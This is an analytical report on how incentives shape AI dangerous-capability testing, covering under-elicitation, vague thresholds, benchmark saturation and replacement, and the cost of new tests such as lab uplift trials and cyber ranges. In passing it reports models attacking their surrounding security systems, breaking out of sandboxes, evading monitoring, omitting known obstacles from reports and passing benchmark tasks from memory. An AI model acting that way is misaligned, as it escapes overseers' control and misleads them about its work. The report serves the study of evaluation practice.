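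### Evidence of under-elicitation

In 2025 there was good evidence that companies were getting lower scores from their models than others could. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already measured 0.51 for the previous version. Anthropic noted that the two figures were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, where the model had one attempt, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 with several attempts.

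These gaps are large enough to move a model across a threshold, but they don't establish a motive. A rushed or inexperienced team would produce the same low scores as a team that wanted them, and Google DeepMind's correction went against its supposed interest.

Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies should train versions of their models to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and then test those versions. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and he found little public evidence that it had followed through. One reader objected, correctly, that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because people keep building better software around it. But companies sometimes have specialised versions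 in-house, and Adler saw no sign that they tested those either.

Testing had improved by 2026. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, for biology tests where refusals would have lowered the scores. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the model had eight attempts. In a variant, it could also study eight earlier attempts by another model, with their scores, and use its tools for 24 hours instead of two. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The model solved many of these and, while doing so, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

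A company trying to keep the score down would be unlikely to do this. But in describing its biology tests, Anthropic doesn't mention a version trained to excel at weapons-related work, the kind Adler asked for. The helpful-only version was also an earlier one that sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but says some of the flaws its experts noticed may be more pronounced in that version. Such flaws were its main reason for deciding that Mythos 5.1 was below the next biological threshold.

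### Scores that don't explain the verdict

Critics also argued in 2025 that company reports did not support their own conclusions, however good the testing was. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company placed it below the High threshold without explaining which result would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which the company treated as possibly dangerous, but the weaker model could still be dangerous.

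The Mythos 5.1 card now gives a threshold for notable ability on each automated biology test and explains what the test is supposed to indicate, but the final decision is still a judgement. The next biological threshold, CB-2, is for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. On the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the best of them. Anthropic calls this test a necessary but insufficient early indicator, and ruled out CB-2 because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make errors that only an expert would catch.

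Those are sensible reasons, and the experts who worked with the model did report such problems. But Anthropic gives no score or rating at which it would have reached the opposite decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi makes the same complaint about the next model's card, though he agrees with its conclusion on biology. He expects small improvements to continue until some model makes a real jump, and doubts that this method would detect that jump in advance.

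The companies' written policies give them similar leeway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors, so the companies' standards could fall together. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company with a low-scoring policy might still test very carefully.

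Developers also change their policies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards, including detailed warning signs, by the time any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a third-level model without publishing those warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise, and that it did define the relevant capability thresholds. In February 2026 the company adopted a policy that puts less emphasis on ruling dangerous capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Mythos system card. The change is defensible because tests can rarely rule a capability out, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a company has ignored a result.

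Besides weak elicitation, a developer that dislikes a high score can revise the threshold, soften what the threshold requires, or avoid saying in advance which score would count as crossing it.

### The reward for dramatic results

Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, thinks the pressure is mostly toward alarming results. Findings about frightening new abilities do well in the press and on social media, so evaluators have a reason to look for them. Developers benefit too, because a finding that a model can scheme or plan supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI, and a finding that it could help a hacker implies that it is good at programming. Companies can promote such results by deciding who gets access to a model and what to feature in its system card.

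Leicht believes that studies of propensity are at a disadvantage because the public hardly distinguishes between a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs and one that does so in 50%. Measuring propensity also takes many more runs than finding one example. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, an evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 1,500 to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. An evaluator who only wants an example can also adjust the prompt until the behaviour appears.

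Such demonstrations are poor evidence for policy. People who were already worried see proof that the model can do something terrible, while sceptics see a model that did what the test set it up to do. Leicht also warns that each alarming result that doesn't affect a release makes the next one easier to ignore. If the model is released and causes no harm, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators were wrong.

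Recent launches support his view of developers. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it advertised that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, up from 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An engineer at Mozilla, which uses Claude models to find bugs in Firefox, called the model "astonishingly good". Anthropic maintains that the model is still below its next cybersecurity threshold, which is for systems that can carry out entire operations alone with new methods of attack. The company can therefore use the high score to sell the model without accepting the restrictions that a higher rating might bring.

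High scores on cybersecurity tests have commercial value because defenders want the same skills as attackers. Few customers want a model that is good at enhancing pathogens, so a high score on a test of that skill has less commercial value. Leicht's argument is strongest for hacking and AI research, while the argument that developers have reason to under-report is strongest for biological weapons.

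Even in cybersecurity, an alarming result can cost a developer sales. Anthropic initially withheld the first Claude Mythos from the public because, according to Zvi's *Claude Mythos*, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack nearly all the world's software. The decision must have been good publicity, but a company interested only in publicity could have published the finding and sold the model anyway.

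Leicht's claim about propensity has held up less well. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the assessment of how the model tends to behave takes up 49 pages, slightly more than the sections on biology, autonomy and cybersecurity combined. Companies now also advertise these results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs of one test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI has also reported unflattering results. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admissions that the newer model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and better at evading monitoring in some tests.

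### Anthropic's threshold statement

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The threshold concerns a doubling in how fast AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate, which is different from doubling each researcher's output. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such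 a doubling or only expects one.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, although METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again found no sustained doubling due to AI. The Mythos 5.2 card, dated 9 November, concluded that the model had not met the threshold either, but called the assessment uncertain. Zvi argues that an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, cannot rule out a factor of 2.

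Up to this point, the case resembles that of the model that scored 65 against a threshold of 70. But one day after publishing a card that suggested the threshold had not been met, Anthropic declared in its prospectus that it had been. The two statements are compatible, since the card assessed one model and the prospectus described where the company's research was heading. Still, a desire for low results doesn't explain the declaration, because Anthropic could have kept citing figures just under 2 and waited for more data.

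A desire for drama doesn't explain it well either. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The wording changed gradually. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

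These revisions look more like careful disclosure to investors. According to National Law Review, officials at the US securities regulator may ask a company to say more about its risks before it sells shares, though not every change results from such a request. Anthropic planned to go public that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. METR had also just published an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which would have made it awkward for Anthropic to say nothing.

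Investors may also have liked the news. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. To them, meeting the threshold is evidence that the plan is working. The immediate obligations also appear modest. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, watching for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more security research. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

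Using forecasts helps safety because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished. It also prevents a company from avoiding the threshold merely by testing its current model badly. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Different people gain from each kind of result, and they would prefer different tests. The designs in the table are inferences from their incentives.

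| Result | Who gains | What they gain | Test design they would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A developer about to release a model | No delay and fewer safeguards | The ordinary model with simple tools, one attempt per task and all-or-nothing grading |
| Low | Customers whose legitimate work resembles misuse | Fewer blocked requests | Complete, realistic attacks, so that knowledge alone does not count as dangerous |
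| High | A developer that sells the same ability | Evidence of skill for customers and investors | Hard tasks with a percentage score that also works as a product comparison |
| High | Evaluators and journalists who want attention | A striking story | A vivid demonstration, with prompts adjusted until the behaviour appears |
| High | Supporters of binding rules | Evidence that voluntary measures are not enough | Specially trained versions of the model and a threshold fixed in advance |
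| Ambiguous | A developer that wants to decide case by case | Freedom to release or restrict the model | Many different tests, no stated trigger and an overall judgement at the end |
| Ambiguous | Both sides of a policy dispute | A result that each can cite | An artificial scenario that shows what a model can do, but not how often it would |

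## How saturated tests are replaced by harder versions

A test that helps sell models has to leave room for the next model to score higher. When the best models all score about the same, the result is no longer worth advertising, and someone usually builds a harder version. This has happened several times with tests of programming and hacking, which companies use both to promote their models and to check how dangerous those models are.

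### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from large developers' model reports and highly cited papers, so the sample leans towards popular tests. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest level anyone expects. If the scores are close together but not near that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, a hard test on which the top five models all score 20% has stagnated, but a better model could still score clearly higher.

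Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the random error expected in that gap:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α)

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

Here n is the number of questions, and α is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much n affects the index. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and near 0 when the gap is comparatively large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were at 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

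Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 0.81 and the fifth-best scores 0.76. With the default α of 0.5, the 500 questions count as √500, or about 22, which gives a standard error of 0.123. The gap of 0.05 is then 0.41 standard errors, and the index is about 0.85, which is high. With an α of 1, all 500 questions count, so the standard error falls to 0.026. The gap becomes 1.93 standard errors, and the index drops to about 0.02, which is low.

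The same scores can make a benchmark count as saturated or unsaturated, depending on α. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and at α = 1 the largest would have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of α, while the order from least to most saturated depends on it much less.

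A low index doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can separate the top models. In the example, 1.93 standard errors is just below the 1.96 that the paper requires for 95% confidence. The formula also doesn't separately check whether scores are near the ceiling, so a stagnated benchmark can get a high value.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, against 42.9% of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered many factors together. The other was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of questions and gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. But more questions also make the measurement more precise.

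Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Private test sets made no visible difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that they slow it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Keeping tests private may still be worthwhile to prevent leaks.

### What a saturated test can still show

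A test that can no longer rank models can still help rule out danger. For example, if the danger threshold on a hacking test is 60% and the five best models all score between 38% and 40% after thorough elicitation, the test can't rank them, but their scores are still evidence that all five are below the threshold. If their scores were spread between 65% and 95%, the test would rank them well but couldn't rule out danger for any of them.

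When scores reach a test's ceiling, the test can no longer show how much more a model can do. METR measures models by how long their tasks would take a human programmer. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The result was good evidence that the model could handle five-hour tasks, but it put almost no useful upper limit on the model's abilities. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the central estimate to 8 hours or 20.

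Formal tests were little help to Anthropic in judging one dangerous capability of Claude Mythos Preview, because the model did very well on the kinds of tasks that are defined well enough to test. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, mainly because of the staff's experience of using it every day. The company admitted that outsiders would find this hard to assess.

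### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a bug or missing feature. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. The changed code must pass tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that worked.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to help decide whether a model had reached the Medium risk level for acting autonomously, a category in its Preparedness Framework at the time. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that some tasks were nearly impossible. One required the model to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task that even one of them considered seriously flawed. That removed 68.3% of the tasks.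 With SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose within groups of similarly difficult tasks, so the improvement did not come only from an easier mix.

Scores on the new version soon became standard in announcements of new models. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies promote models with such scores and that other firms use them to decide which tools to buy. The same score therefore served both as advertising and as part of OpenAI's evidence about risk.

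By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function with a name that the description didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

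These percentages apply only to the problems that o3 had trouble with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that about 82 of those problems are flawed, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best model's score.

Some of the existing scores probably came partly from memory rather than programming skill. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total gain over the previous six months. They may not be the tasks that produced the gain, but improvements of this size were no longer good evidence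 of better programming.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks, which shows that they had seen those tasks in training but not how much this had raised their scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) roughly measured the effect by excluding contaminated tasks, which lowered the scores of the ten best entries by at most 11.8% overall but by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that much of SWE-bench Verified was open to contamination but confirmed fewer actual cases. Memorization was therefore a real problem, but it did not explain most of the score. It seems to have mattered most on hard tasks, the kind that a harder version adds.

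OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Many of the problems would take a professional hours or days, and some come from startups' private code. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the licences on the open-source code make AI companies less likely to train on it. At launch the best models scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

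In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, when asked what attracted her to the replacement benchmark, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI first said that it was harder, then that it was more varied and less contaminated. Her colleague Mia Glaese already expected the field would have to replace it too. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen the benchmark to make its own models look good, since they were behind some rivals on it at the time.

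SWE-bench Pro lasted less than a year. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate one by software engineers found 34.1%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would therefore have scored between about 66% and 73%, so the best model must have passed a good number of broken tasks to reach 80.3%.

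Some of those tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete answer could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models also copied the solution from the project's history. After Artificial Analysis replaced it with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's coding index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Companies therefore have a stake in which replacement becomes the standard.

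*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new benchmark partly because the top four models on DeepSWE were within 0.9 points of each other by November. Engineers wrote new tasks for software they knew well, and the researchers selected 100 tasks partly because they were hard for current models. The best model scored 67.3%. The paper argues that a benchmark with such close scores can't be used to tell models apart, however good its tasks are. This is a good reason to replace a leaderboard, but it doesn't justify replacing a test for dangerous capabilities.

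The newer benchmarks have longer tasks and better safeguards against copying, but they still mostly measure whether a model can change existing code so that it passes someone else's checks. OpenAI said in 2024 that this covered only a narrow part of the autonomy risk it wanted to track.

### Harder hacking tests

Cybench, released in 2024, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview, which solved each one in all ten attempts, and the company said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a founder of Armadin, which sells AI-run security testing, as saying that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The agents had extra training and help from human experts, and by late 2025 Armadin considered those benchmarks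 "totally saturated". Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim, but published scores largely support it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 93% on CVE-Bench and 83.6% on CyberGym, two tests that use known software flaws.

Newer tests left more room for improvement. The same survey gives a best score of about 70% on ExploitBench and 35% on ExploitGym, where models must turn a known flaw into a working attack. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports an estimate from ExploitGym's makers that only 60–70% of its flaws can be used for a full attack under the standard settings. By that estimate, a model that scored 35% under those settings would have reached about half of the maximum possible score.

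Scores can be spread out using far fewer resources. *CT0* (2026) describes a comparison on 33 Cybench puzzles in which the two best systems solved 28 and 27, with three attempts per puzzle and up to 300 steps per attempt. For their own model, the researchers used a version that divides the 40 puzzles into 171 guided steps and gives the model one attempt at each, on a small budget. The strongest system scored 56.1% on this version.

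This change is sensible for comparing models, but it would be a bad way to rule out danger, because a single attempt on a small budget is weak elicitation and a real attacker can try again. Someone who saw only the 56.1% might conclude that hacking was still difficult for these systems, when the more generous test had already shown otherwise.

Harder tests have also revealed differences between models that matter for safety. In early 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the confusion arose because some testers had used an early version of the model and many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The released version was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. When Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one scale, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3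 to 13 months.

Epoch AI could not make the same comparison for finding flaws in source code, because no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Instead, it looked at how many flaws 21 organisations had reported. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws was 262% above the 2025 average, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them, so the increase does not show how much better the model was. An attacker needs to find a flaw before exploiting it, yet builders had produced several new tests of exploitation and had no unsaturated test of finding flaws, except perhaps a private test at Anthropic that covers both.

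Some replacements change what the model has to do. Anthropic built one that is closer to a real attack, using crashes that an earlier model had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, but the model must still work out which crashes are useful and turn one into an attack that runs its own code. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, but nearly all its successes used the same two bugs. Anthropic then made a second version without those bugs, which refined the test but did not change the task.

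Making the tests still more realistic is expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that someone asked EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set the size of Cybench would cost $2 million to $4 million before any spending on test software. One AI company replied that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.

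The requested test would be both harder and better at measuring danger, because a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws is doing what a skilled attacker does. But the client asked for a more difficult edition of an already popular benchmark, and the difficulty makes the flaws expensive.

### Righetti's objection

Luca Righetti, in a 2024 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argued that developers of dangerous AI would keep making their tests harder without agreeing on what would prove danger. His example is a company that wants to know whether its model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon. The model does well on a biology exam, but critics say it is only repeating facts anyone could look up. Experts then write questions that are hard to answer with a search engine, and the model matches PhD students. Critics now object that answering questions doesn't show laboratory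 skill. The company tests whether the model can work out why an experiment failed, and the model does badly, so the company releases it.

If the next model passes, critics can still say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask or how to carry out the advice. Passing therefore never quite justifies delaying a release, even though failing is enough to justify one. Righetti warned that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

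He suggested starting from a test that would convince almost everyone. Amateurs would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, three months and access to a simple laboratory, and would have to find the method and buy the equipment. Even if nobody ran this exact trial, he wanted people to agree in advance on tests realistic enough to justify action.

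His forecast about scores has mostly come true, since leading models now beat experts on questions about failed experiments and virology. The main exception is a test that OpenAI adapted from FutureHouse. It fits his argument rather well, because OpenAI made the questions harder by removing the multiple-choice options.

Righetti was too pessimistic about whether companies would act, as OpenAI's precautions with ChatGPT agent show. But the problem he described has reappeared at Anthropic's next biological threshold, where the company has not said what test result would be sufficient. The laboratory trial with 153 participants also covered much less than the complete project he proposed.

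Part of his argument also relies too heavily on failed tests. He wrote that a model that fails is probably safe, but he noted that in the FutureHouse study the human experts could use tools and the models could not. Some of the failures that reassured people in 2024 may have come from weak elicitation.

### The case for refinement

Old tests are worth improving even if nobody cares about the rankings, because an unfair test can make a dangerous model look safe. GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench doubled after OpenAI removed the bad tasks, so a developer relying on the original would have badly underestimated the model's ability. Fixing such errors is less exciting than inventing a new test, but it improves the evidence on risk.

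Old tests also make it possible to see trends. Epoch AI could say that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend only because many earlier models had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The first result from a new test can show that a model can do something, but not whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew over two years. If METR added longer tasks to its existing set, it could keep measuring in hours and compare new models with old ones. But Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. Even so, the task would cost much less than one unpublished software flaw.

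Evaluators know more about how a familiar kind of test can go wrong than a new kind. Vrdoljak and colleagues could draw on years of complaints about SWE-bench. Before accepting a task, they checked that the task author's solution received full marks and that unchanged code received none. For 30 tasks they also wrote cheating solutions, which the grader had to reject. They gave partial credit because four of their seven models would otherwise have scored between 1% and 4%, too low to show that any was clearly better than the others. The designers of a test for a new risk would have to discover many of its problems for themselves.

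Saturation is not always a reason to discard a test. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, point out that saturation depends on which models evaluators compare and how they run the test, and that it doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. A hacking test that every leading model passes can still serve as a cheap first check on smaller models. If a smaller model fails badly after thorough elicitation, evaluators can skip the expensive tests for it.

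These arguments are strongest when the existing test measures the right ability and has fixable faults, and they barely apply to abilities that no test covers. Writing harder programming tasks also takes time away from developing a test for finding unknown flaws, and companies are much more likely to want to announce a score on the programming tasks.

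## What new kinds of test cost and who pays for them

A new kind of test for dangerous capabilities usually costs more than another set of questions, and its makers are less likely to earn the money back. Four tests from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the cost. One had novices work in a real laboratory, one had AI models attack a simulated company network, and two covered different parts of AI research.

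### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's threat model for biology concerns a novice who lacks practical laboratory skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested actual novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

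The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them goals and a list of available materials, including some they didn't need, but no procedures. The three main tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble two DNA molecules and produce a harmless virus. Together these roughly follow the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

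The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. A standard formula gives the number of people that each group needs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The z values are 1.645 and 1.282 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, for which the formula gives about 72 people per group. To detect a doubling of the 6.6% they observed, they would have needed about 350 per group. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore weak evidence that 2025 models did not help novices.

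A large enough trial would be expensive. Participants in the real trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would have cost about $450,000. Wages for 700 people would cost about $2 million, before any spending on the laboratory, staff or materials. The grants for the real trial came from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. The results came out almost six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models.

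An uplift study can also use written questions, which is much cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on a group of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. With AI, the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. People with AI scored lower than people without it on only one test, a long-form virology test (0.534 versus 0.582).

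Both studies came out in February 2026, but they measured different things. Their results are compatible, though they may seem to conflict, because a novice with AI may answer many more questions correctly and still fail at the lab work. A funder who chose the cheaper design would have got a clearer and more alarming result, but weaker evidence about whether a novice could make a virus.

### Simulated company networks

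A cyber range is a network of computers, usually virtual ones, that evaluators build for practice attacks. The attacker has to get in, gain more access rights and move from machine to machine, as in a real break-in, whereas a capture-the-flag puzzle often contains just one weakness to find.

The UK's AI Security Institute built a test range that imitates a company network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed the attack. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't have to sell its tests or win a grant.

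Most of the cost of a cyber range comes before the first test. Experts have traditionally written the network layout, services and attack scenarios by hand, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as slow and costly. The survey covers ARCeR, a newer system that builds ranges from plain-language descriptions, and concludes that such tools can speed up the work but don't replace experts in designing the scenarios.

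After that, evaluators can reset the range and test the next model. But a range can saturate like any other test, and the institute's did once GPT-6.2 Astra could break in every time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports success rates of 41% to 100% for AI attackers on ranges that include professional and military-grade exercises with more than 20 machines. Those rates fell to between 0% and 55% when an AI agent defended the network.

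An AI defender should keep a range difficult for longer, because progress in AI improves both sides. But a defender makes the score harder to interpret. A model that succeeds 30% of the time may be a weak attacker or may have faced a strong defender, and its score could fall next year only because the defender has improved. To find out whether a model has reached a danger threshold, evaluators would have to choose a defender that resembles the security of real companies and keep it fixed. A range without a defender still shows what a model could do to an unmonitored network.

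Ranges can also be used in ordinary model comparisons. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes them in a larger collection of hacking tests and reports that a model called alias1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. This comparison is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether a model that scores 50% is dangerous.

### Choosing experiments

An AI model that writes excellent code can still waste computing power on uninformative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental research taste, meaning how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened without offering advice. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't raise its score by being a better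 programmer.

The benchmark has eight tasks, on topics such as selecting training data, and each run can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, whose recent employers included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the tasks with the same Coder. They used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

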